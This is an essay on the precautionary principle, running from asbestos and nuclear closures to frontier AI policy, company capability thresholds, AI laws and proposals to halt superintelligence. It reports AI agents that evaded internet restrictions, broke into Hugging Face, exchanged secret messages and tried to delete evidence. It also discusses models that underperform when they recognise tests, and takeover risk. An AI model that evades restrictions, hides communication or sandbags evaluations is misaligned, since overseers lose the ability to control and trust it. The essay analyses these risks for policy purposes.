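Cass Sunstein's best-known objection, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is to a much stricter rule than the European one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this rule requires officials to regulate anything that might endanger people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. But regulation carries risks too. A regulator who keeps a new medicine off the market protects patients from its side effects but exposes them to the disease it might have treated. A country that closes nuclear plants may burn more coal. The strict rule therefore forbids both approving and refusing the medicine, and both running and closing the plants.

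Sunstein also explains that people think such a rule tells them what to do because they notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than forgone gains, remember vivid accidents, trust what seems natural, and forget that one change causes others. Someone who fears a reactor accident may not think about the smoke from the coal plant that replaces the reactor.

Alan Randall replies that the contradiction depends on assuming that any risk triggers the precautionary principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. A plausibility threshold removes the first assumption, because officials can ignore speculative dangers, whether of acting or of not acting. Steel's proportionality requirement addresses remedies that are as dangerous as the original threat. Together, the two requirements remove the contradiction in most cases.

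Regulators still have to compare the risks of acting and not acting when both are credible. In the 1970s American scientists found that nitrites, which manufacturers add to bacon and ham, can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare, often fatal food poisoning, and nobody had found a single substitute that did everything nitrites did. In 1978 regulators required less nitrite in bacon, combined with vitamin C or a similar chemical that blocks the harmful reaction. Average nitrite residues in cured meat eventually fell by four fifths without weakening the protection against botulism. Sunstein's objection is a good reason to look for remedies like this one, but sometimes none exists.

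The history of regulation suggests that not everyone follows even weak versions of the precautionary principle, although Sunstein and other critics call these versions trivial because they think everyone already does.

### Missed warnings

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, collects 14 histories of hazards that became clear only after years of warnings. Asbestos is the best known. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain began regulating dust in asbestos factories in 1931. By around 1960 doctors had good evidence linking asbestos to lung cancer and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, but Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. According to a Dutch estimate, a ban in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma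 was plausible but unproven, would have spared about 34,000 victims and saved roughly €19 billion in clean-up and compensation.

Another case is diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. A trial in 1953 found that it did not work, but American doctors kept prescribing it until 1971, when researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the patients' daughters. Patients would have lost no benefit if doctors had stopped in 1953, so even weak evidence of harm would have been enough reason to stop. The collection also covers the antibiotics in the Pfizer case. A British committee had recommended restricting their use in animal feed in 1969, almost thirty years before the EU ban.

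These cases are strong evidence against waiting for proof but weaker evidence for acting on speculation, because many of the warnings were well supported. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* notes that the histories include surprises as well as "clear evidence of hazards" that people ignored. Deane was describing sick workers, so a regulator could have responded to her without a special rule about unproven threats. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis might also have favoured banning asbestos by 1965, if officials had been willing to use rough probabilities.

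### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The editors of the 2001 collection asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the Agency's second collection, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm, most of them from a few books and articles critical of regulation, including one by Wildavsky.

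Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence gave scientists "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk was not real. To judge the evidence, they relied first on international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national agencies, and on journal articles where neither had reviewed the subject. Their full list breaks down as follows.

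| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unclear | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators took no action | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only some of the harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

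Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. The figures do show that critics often called real dangers imaginary. But the count of four false alarms is a minimum, because the 32 unclear cases might include many more. A few harmless products could remain unclear indefinitely because it is so hard to prove that something never causes harm. Among only the cases classed as false alarms or real risks, one in eight was a false alarm.

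The categories also leave out some of the harm that concerned critics. The vaccine scare led some British parents not to vaccinate their children, but it doesn't count because no regulator acted on it. DDT counts as a real risk, but critics objected to restricting this insecticide because they said it allowed malaria to return. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published their criteria so that others could repeat the analysis.

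The four confirmed false alarms were all American. In one, the US Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra maize in 1971 because it expected a plant disease to destroy much of the crop, but the disease did far less damage than the year before. In another, the government required warning labels in 1977 on products containing saccharin, a sweetener that gave rats bladder cancer by a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people. In a third, the Food and Drug Administration was slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs, even after international reviews had found irradiated food safe to eat.

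The fourth and most harmful case was the American influenza vaccination programme of 1976. Early that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain that resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire population. No pandemic followed, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the programme because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The syndrome affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

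Acting on a false alarm can still be a good decision. The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost about $225 million, while the influenza pandemic of 1968 killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country about $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented all the losses from a similar pandemic, the programme was worth the money as long as the chance of one was above about 6 per cent, or 12 per cent if vaccination would have prevented only half the losses. Experts at the time had reason to think the chance was higher, since they believed that every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic.

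The government's mistake was to neglect a cheaper option. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Senior officials thought distribution would then take too long, but the advisory committee never discussed the idea properly. Later that year, a British experiment on six volunteers suggested that the virus was mild and not very contagious, which is the kind of information that makes waiting worthwhile.

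### Closing nuclear plants in Japan and Germany

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan stopped all its reactors and Germany closed about half its nuclear capacity within a few years. These closures are a better test of precaution's costs than the decline of nuclear construction in the United States, which critics often blame on fear after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Hansen and Tickner point out that American companies had already postponed 122 of 191 planned reactors by late 1975, largely because of high costs and weak demand for electricity.

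In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) studied the effects of Japan's nuclear closures. Power companies replaced nuclear energy with imported fossil fuels and raised their prices, by more in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. The economists compared these regions and found that higher prices led households to use less electricity, and that more people died during very cold weather as a result. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which have about 28 per cent of the population. If the rest of the country responded the same way, the national total would be roughly 4,500.

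A research brief by Neidell and colleagues gives about 1,232 deaths from the Fukushima evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, and concludes that stopping Japan's reactors contributed to more deaths than the accident did. This doesn't show that the closures were a mistake, because closing reactors in 2012 could not save anyone from an accident in 2011. The relevant comparison is with the future accidents that the closures might have prevented. Fukushima had just revealed a serious weakness in Japanese safety planning, and other plants might have shared it. That was a good reason to stop and inspect them, but a weaker reason to keep them closed for years. The revised version of the paper, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, omits the comparison with the accident from its abstract.

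The evacuation was also a precaution, and by these figures it killed about nine times as many people as the radiation is expected to. It presumably prevented some radiation deaths, but many of the people it killed were elderly patients whom rescuers moved in a hurry. The deaths in cold weather resulted from higher prices rather than the lack of nuclear power itself, so the government might have prevented some by subsidising heating for people at risk.

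In Germany, most of the estimated deaths came from air pollution. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to train a model that predicted how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year and that the total cost was about $12 billion a year. The 2022 published version gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion.

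We can use the first estimate to calculate how dangerous the reactors would have had to be for closure to save lives. The Reactor Safety Study put the yearly chance of a core meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor, or about 1 in 2,000 for ten reactors. Each meltdown would have to kill about 2.2 million people to match the deaths from pollution. If the study underestimated the risk tenfold, each would still have to kill 220,000, far more than most estimates of Chernobyl's death toll. The calculation leaves out nuclear waste, contaminated land and the distress of evacuation, but these harms would have to be very large to change the result.

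The main dispute is about what would have happened otherwise. Supporters of the German policy argue that closing reactors was part of a political bargain that also produced rapid growth in wind and solar power. If so, keeping the reactors might have meant less renewable power, and the model overstates the harm of closing them because it assumes the same amount either way. In 2019, Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato made a different comparison, estimating that Germany and Japan together could have prevented about 28,000 deaths from air pollution between 2011 and 2017 if they had cut coal instead of nuclear power. Their estimate is a fair criticism of the order in which the two countries closed their plants, but it includes the benefits of closing coal plants that might have stayed open anyway.

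### Is Europe more precautionary than the United States?

Comparing Europe with the United States might show what precaution costs overall if Europe were much more cautious. Many people assume it is, because European law endorses the precautionary principle and American law mostly does not. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener and colleagues tested this assumption in a 2005 paper led by the economist James Hammitt. They compiled a list of nearly 3,000 risks, drew 100 at random, and scored which of the two regulated each risk more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004.

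Averaged over all the risks, they found no significant difference in strictness between Europe and the United States. They found some evidence that Europe became modestly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but for most risks the relative position did not change. *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by Wiener and others, reached a similar conclusion from detailed case studies. Europe was stricter about genetically modified crops, hormones in beef and climate change, while the United States was stricter about fine particles in the air and about keeping mad cow disease out of donated blood.

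The random sample is much better than comparing famous disputes, which tend to be famous because the two sides disagree. But it gives minor risks the same weight as major ones, so the average could hide a large difference on the few risks that matter most. The scores also measure how strict the rules were, not whether they saved lives. The results still show that a government's support for the principle is a poor guide to how cautiously it regulates, so critics and supporters cannot simply attribute Europe's economic problems or its better health to the principle.

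### Why the records cannot be added up

The victims of asbestos are hard to weigh against the costs of swine flu vaccination and the nuclear closures, partly because researchers did not draw these cases from a random sample of warnings. The Agency's editors chose hazards that had turned out to be real, so their collection cannot show how many other early warnings came to nothing. Hansen and Tickner started from lists of precautions that critics had chosen to attack, and economists studied the nuclear closures because they were large and sudden.

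Successful precautions are hard to see. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, is an exception. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. We know what she prevented only because other countries allowed the drug. If every country had refused it, thalidomide might now look like a harmless medicine that overcautious officials had kept from patients. The costs of precaution can be just as hard to see, because nobody can identify the people who would have been saved by a promising drug that a company abandoned.

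The number of false alarms also depends on how much evidence regulators required. Hansen and Tickner suggest that they found so few partly because agencies had concentrated on avoiding false alarms, which weakens their own conclusion. If regulators acted only on strong evidence, most of their actions would prove justified. A rule that required less evidence would add weaker cases, and more of those would be mistakes. The record therefore cannot show that much greater precaution would cost little.

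None of these records includes human extinction, and no human record could. People eventually learned about asbestos by counting its victims, and could then ban it, but no one could do that after extinction. The share of past warnings that were justified is also a poor guide when the harm from missing a single real warning would outweigh everything else. Suppose each false alarm costs $1 billion and a missed catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If precautions work, acting on every warning is worthwhile as long as more than about one in 10,000 is real. A list of 88 cases is far too short to show whether the true share exceeds that, even if the cases were a random sample and the next warning were of the same kind.

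## Precautionary rules for frontier AI in company policy and law

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have adopted precautionary rules for disasters that have not happened yet, such as an amateur using a chatbot to make a biological weapon. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have followed and that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on these policies.

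The policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards. Each threshold also needs a rule about evidence, because tests rarely settle whether a model has crossed it.

### The rule-out trigger

Under a rule-out trigger, a developer applies stronger safeguards whenever tests fail to exclude a dangerous ability, rather than waiting until tests show that the model has it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a trigger of this kind in May 2025. The company could keep its ordinary safeguards only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. As in the Wingspread statement, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to go ahead. But a developer who cannot prove safety can keep the model if it adds protections.

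Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer's test detects this ability in 80 per cent of the models that have it and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those that don't. If the test flags the model, the probability rises to 67 per cent. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 5 per cent. After a clean result, a developer who takes extra precautions only when the ability is more likely than not would release the model with ordinary safeguards. A developer who requires a probability below 1 per cent would not do so after either result, so the test cannot change that developer's decision. A test that missed only 2 per cent of dangerous models could change it, because a clean result would lower the probability to about 0.6 per cent.

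The trigger therefore gives developers a reason to build better tests. But as models improve, the same test will clear fewer of them. If the initial probability is 50 per cent instead of 20, the probability is still about 2 per cent after a clean result on the better test.

Whether 1 per cent is a sensible limit depends on what the safeguards cost. If they cost $50 million and would prevent a $5 billion loss when the ability is real, they are worth having at any probability above 1 per cent.

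### Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used the trigger in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not, but it expected later models to come closer to the threshold, so it started preparing early.

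The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under ASL-3, automatic classifiers check users' requests and the model's answers, and block a narrow range of weapons information. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers. The weights are a large file, so one control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which gives staff more time to notice someone copying them.

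These measures seem proportionate, because even weak evidence can justify a precaution that is reversible and has small drawbacks. The classifiers use some extra computing power and occasionally block a legitimate question, but they don't affect most uses of the model. Anthropic also reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

Other developers did much the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons.

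### OpenAI from biology to cybersecurity

The top two levels of dangerous ability in OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, are High and Critical. In June 2025 the company warned that its models were approaching High in biology, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer. According to its safety document, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High as a precaution. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) is less careful, reporting that the agent "did indeed rate 'high'".

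In cybersecurity, OpenAI started preparing before it had a model to test. Its models' success rate in a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27 to 76 per cent between August and November 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* says the company responded by planning as though each new model could reach the High capability level. A trend is weaker evidence than a test of the model itself, but new security systems take time to build.

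On 7 August 2026 OpenAI used the trigger at its highest level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in an unreleased model called Astra. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help.
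- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all uses in which the model could act on other systems. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. It released Astra two days later, with tighter limits on access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

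These precautions were much more burdensome than Anthropic's classifiers. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run for longer. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The rule-out trigger was not the only reason for these burdens. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to an incident shortly beforehand, in which AI agents in one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident.

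The trigger also did not settle whether Astra was safe to release. OpenAI still had to judge whether its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model, so OpenAI's decision to release it relied on other safeguards to stop enough of those attempts.

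### What the British tests confirmed

On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published its own results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The tests used a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had assessed in August, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

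This is good evidence that OpenAI's August warning about Astra's abilities was not a false alarm. OpenAI had already confirmed the warning itself, but a company can benefit from describing its product as extraordinarily powerful, so it helps that an outside body reached a similar conclusion with a different test. The timing also supports the trigger, because waiting for the institute's results would have delayed stronger safeguards by almost four months, and the model was public for nearly three of them. Even the institute admitted that the pace of progress caught it off guard, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

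But the results don't show that OpenAI's safeguards work, because the institute switched the cyber safeguards off, or how the models would do against a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending the simulated network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing firm Irregular, also found a sharp rise in cyber ability, but Astra solved none of the tasks in Irregular's hardest category.

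The institute's tests also cannot show that releasing Astra was the right decision, which depends on how much harm attackers do with it, how much it helps defenders, and what other companies would have released anyway. One correct warning is little evidence of how often the trigger raises false alarms, because a developer who treated every new model as dangerous would also have been right about Astra.

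### Who applies the thresholds

The companies choose the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve it.

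Anthropic must commission an outside review if the trust asks for one. Otherwise, it must do so only if it concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the assessment leaves out important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. But they receive the assessment at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the company has made its decision. An annual outside audit checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. CERN's reviews of its own collider had a similar weakness, although CERN was not competing with other laboratories to finish first.

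Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for laws requiring risk assessments, audits and "embedded evaluators", outside experts who have much the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. They could notice a problem before the company makes a decision, which an auditor who reads a finished report cannot do, but they may also come to share the outlook of the people they work with.

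Companies can also move the thresholds. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. On 14 May, days before it released Claude Opus 4, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. An article published on the day of the release was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Anthropic explained the May change by saying that it worried mainly about large numbers of people misusing an unguarded model, and that a universal method of bypassing the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee. The argument is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it long before the release.

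The threshold for automating AI research shows how hard these definitions can be. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Suppose the effective scale of AI systems, which combines computing power with better methods, normally grows ninefold a year. Doubling the speed means achieving two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross the threshold by only making up for a slowdown. If growth would have fallen to threefold without AI's help, and AI restores it to ninefold, AI has doubled the speed of progress compared with what it would have been, but overall progress is no faster than before.

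Anthropic argues that progress would then probably continue at the same rate rather than accelerate. This makes sense if the danger is runaway acceleration, but it may delay the warning. If whatever was slowing progress later disappeared, the acceleration could come quickly.

Tests can also miss abilities. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had not used basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It responded by publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists other possibilities that could undermine its conclusions. Models may have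 stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, new abilities may appear suddenly as models grow, and models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

A rule-out trigger gives some protection against weak tests, because a poor result does not count as proof of safety. It gives less protection when the tests all mislead in the same way. If a model deliberately performs badly whenever it recognises a test, running more of the same tests will make its developer more confident without making the model any safer. The extra tests share an assumption, and Kent feared the same was true of the arguments that colliders were safe.

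Another weakness is that a company may identify a danger and still go ahead. Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. Its policy now separates the measures it will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace.

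Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if the company has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case for safety. It will also delay such a model to match its competitors' safeguards if all of them can show they have contained the risk. But Anthropic has not promised to wait if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, so the policy is least binding when competition is strongest. GovAI reasonably thinks that, on balance, being honest about this is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow.

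The policy leaves Anthropic free to do more than it has promised. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety measures could catch up. The pause limits outsiders' use of the models, but employees and AI agents inside the company may still use them.

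### What the laws count as foreseeable

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, made some of these practices compulsory. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

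The law does not count harm from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form. This exclusion resembles Hansson's check on worst cases, which is to consider whether the same harm would be just as plausible without the activity.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If a criminal misused a model, the developer would have been responsible only if the misuse was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of its actions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to remove the ban and base the text on California's law.

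The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of harms. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including "reasonably foreseeable" effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. An EU code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk stays within the limit. The code endorses the precautionary principle by name, especially for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess.

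| Rule | Loss that counts | Test of evidence | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | A foreseeable and material risk | Binding since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | An unreasonable risk | Rewritten before it took effect |
| RAISE Act, as rewritten | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Binding from January 2027 |
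| EU AI Act | Serious harm to health, safety, rights or society, with no fixed number of deaths | Actual or reasonably foreseeable effects | Binding, although the code of practice is voluntary |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to treat any risk as foreseeable. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until then, it is hard to say how much evidence of danger the accord will require before a company has to act.

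A harm can be foreseeable without being likely, so foreseeability tests cover unproven dangers but not wild speculation. Like the American environmental rule of 1986, they can miss dangers nobody has studied, because those are hard to foresee. Company thresholds partly fill this gap. Once OpenAI has announced that it cannot rule out Critical cyber ability in a model, it can hardly argue later that a cyberattack using that model was unforeseeable. But this could discourage companies from making such announcements. SB 53 reduces the temptation to stay silent by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and forbidding false statements about catastrophic risk.

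SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. This does not make every company promise enforceable. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as threats to humanity's existence, not the law's definition, and deals with the law's requirements in separate documents. The law's definition covers much smaller disasters. A disaster that killed 51 people would count, while one of Anthropic's thresholds concerns weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19.

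### The evidence dilemma

Lawmakers have to decide how much evidence to demand before they require anything more than reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI's abilities change quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may impose rules that don't work and are hard to remove, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected against a harm that has already become serious.

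Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demands for strong evidence have often delayed regulation. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies, for example, called for more research while their products continued to harm people. The evidence about AI is also skewed. Companies control much of it and can choose what to publish, some harms are easier to measure than others, and unprecedented harms have no record. Governments that wait for proof before regulating therefore give companies a reason not to look for it.

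The tobacco comparison works best as a warning that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that the demand is always wrong. By the 1950s scientists had good evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the tobacco companies spent decades disputing it. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, and expert estimates of the risk range from almost nothing to near certainty. Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures that would mostly produce more evidence, including model registration, independent testing, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They don't ask governments to regulate as if the worst fears were true, and the measures would be useful whether the danger turned out to be large or small.

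*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for basing policy on evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned it after vetoing a stricter AI safety bill in 2024, partly because he thought the bill lacked an empirical basis. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the work. The report recommends rules that target real risks without sacrificing AI's benefits, and that lawmakers can adjust as they learn more. It accepts simulations, adversarial testing and lessons from other industries as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened, noting that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

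On this broader definition, the two positions are much closer than their titles suggest. Both favour transparency, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 adopted several of these ideas. Astra provides the kind of evidence the California group would accept, because tests revealed a dangerous ability without anyone having to wait for a major attack.

They leave open what a government should do when this evidence is alarming but inconclusive. Suppose an outside tester reported that a new model might help a small group kill thousands of people, and the developer could not show otherwise. SB 53 would require the developer to follow its own published framework, but it would not stop the release if that framework allowed it.

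## Whether precaution supports halting the most advanced AI

Because SB 53 might not stop the release of a dangerous model, some campaigners want governments to prevent anyone from building the most advanced models. The best-known demand is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for going ahead. The institute counts more than 71,000 signatures, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that five of the signatories are Nobel laureates.

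The *Statement on Superintelligence* is more specific than the Wingspread rule because it states both the precaution to take and the proof of safety that would end it.

### The case for a halt

The most detailed plan is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned about superintelligence. They argue that nobody writes an AI system's goals. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can say with certainty how the resulting system will behave in new situations. Present systems sometimes lie and cheat despite their developers' efforts. A system far more capable than people might take control permanently, so humanity would not get a second attempt. Many experts put the chance of extinction at around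 10 per cent, and Scher and colleagues consider even that unacceptable.

One proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover models like those of 2025. Inspectors would track AI chips, but people could keep using existing models.

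The plan also restricts research, because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. After five years at that rate, an unmonitored training run of about 4 × 10²¹ operations could match one at today's upper limit. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that their plan would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and give up the American lead.

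### Gardiner's conditions applied to AI

Gardiner's version of maximin would support a halt only if his four conditions hold. The first is that the probabilities are unknown or the estimates are very unreliable. This seems to hold, since expert estimates range from zero to near certainty. But anyone who accepts a 10 per cent risk hardly needs maximin. That risk implies 800 million expected deaths, so the expected value rule would also favour a halt unless the halt did little good or the gains from continuing were enormous. The condition matters more for persuading sceptics, and many of them reject it because they are confident the risk is tiny.

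People disagree most about the second condition, that the gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little. Under a halt, that minimum is roughly today's AI. A healthy person might be content with that, but someone with an incurable disease might not. In Shue's version of the argument, the question is instead whether some people may endanger others for the sake of gains. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, though the driver, unlike the companies, asks the passengers first. He thinks the companies need democratic consent, but not the consent of every person, because individual vetoes would block almost any large project.

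Almost everyone agrees that extinction is unacceptable, so continuing development meets the third condition. But maximin also needs an alternative with a better worst case. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country outside the agreement, or a secret project inside it, might build superintelligence anyway. Enforcing the ban could also lead to conflict. If extinction is possible under both options, maximin does not favour the halt. Supporters of the halt then have to argue that it makes extinction less likely, which is reasonable but relies on probabilities.

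The fourth condition, that the threat is realistic, has become easier to defend. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, US senator Bernie Sanders (2026) recounts that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet, exchanged secret messages and tried to delete the evidence. This was the incident in which agents broke into Hugging Face. It shows that AI systems can evade control and coordinate with one another, but not that they could defeat a determined human response or would want to. That seems enough to pass a plausibility threshold, but it doesn't establish how likely a takeover is.

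### One release or the whole series

The answer also depends on how many decisions a government considers at once. The philosopher Johanna Thoma has shown that a precautionary rule can permit every act in a series, because each adds too little risk to trigger it, while forbidding the whole series. Kate Vredenburgh applies this to AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025). A government that considers a single release sees a very small extra risk and large benefits, such as better medical care, so precaution may even require the release. If it considers all future releases together, precaution may require it to stop them. The principle does not specify which scope to use, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to choose the narrow one, as they have with climate change.

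The wider scope seems better, because people will face the total risk, not just one release's share of it. But it requires someone with authority over every developer's releases, which nobody currently has.

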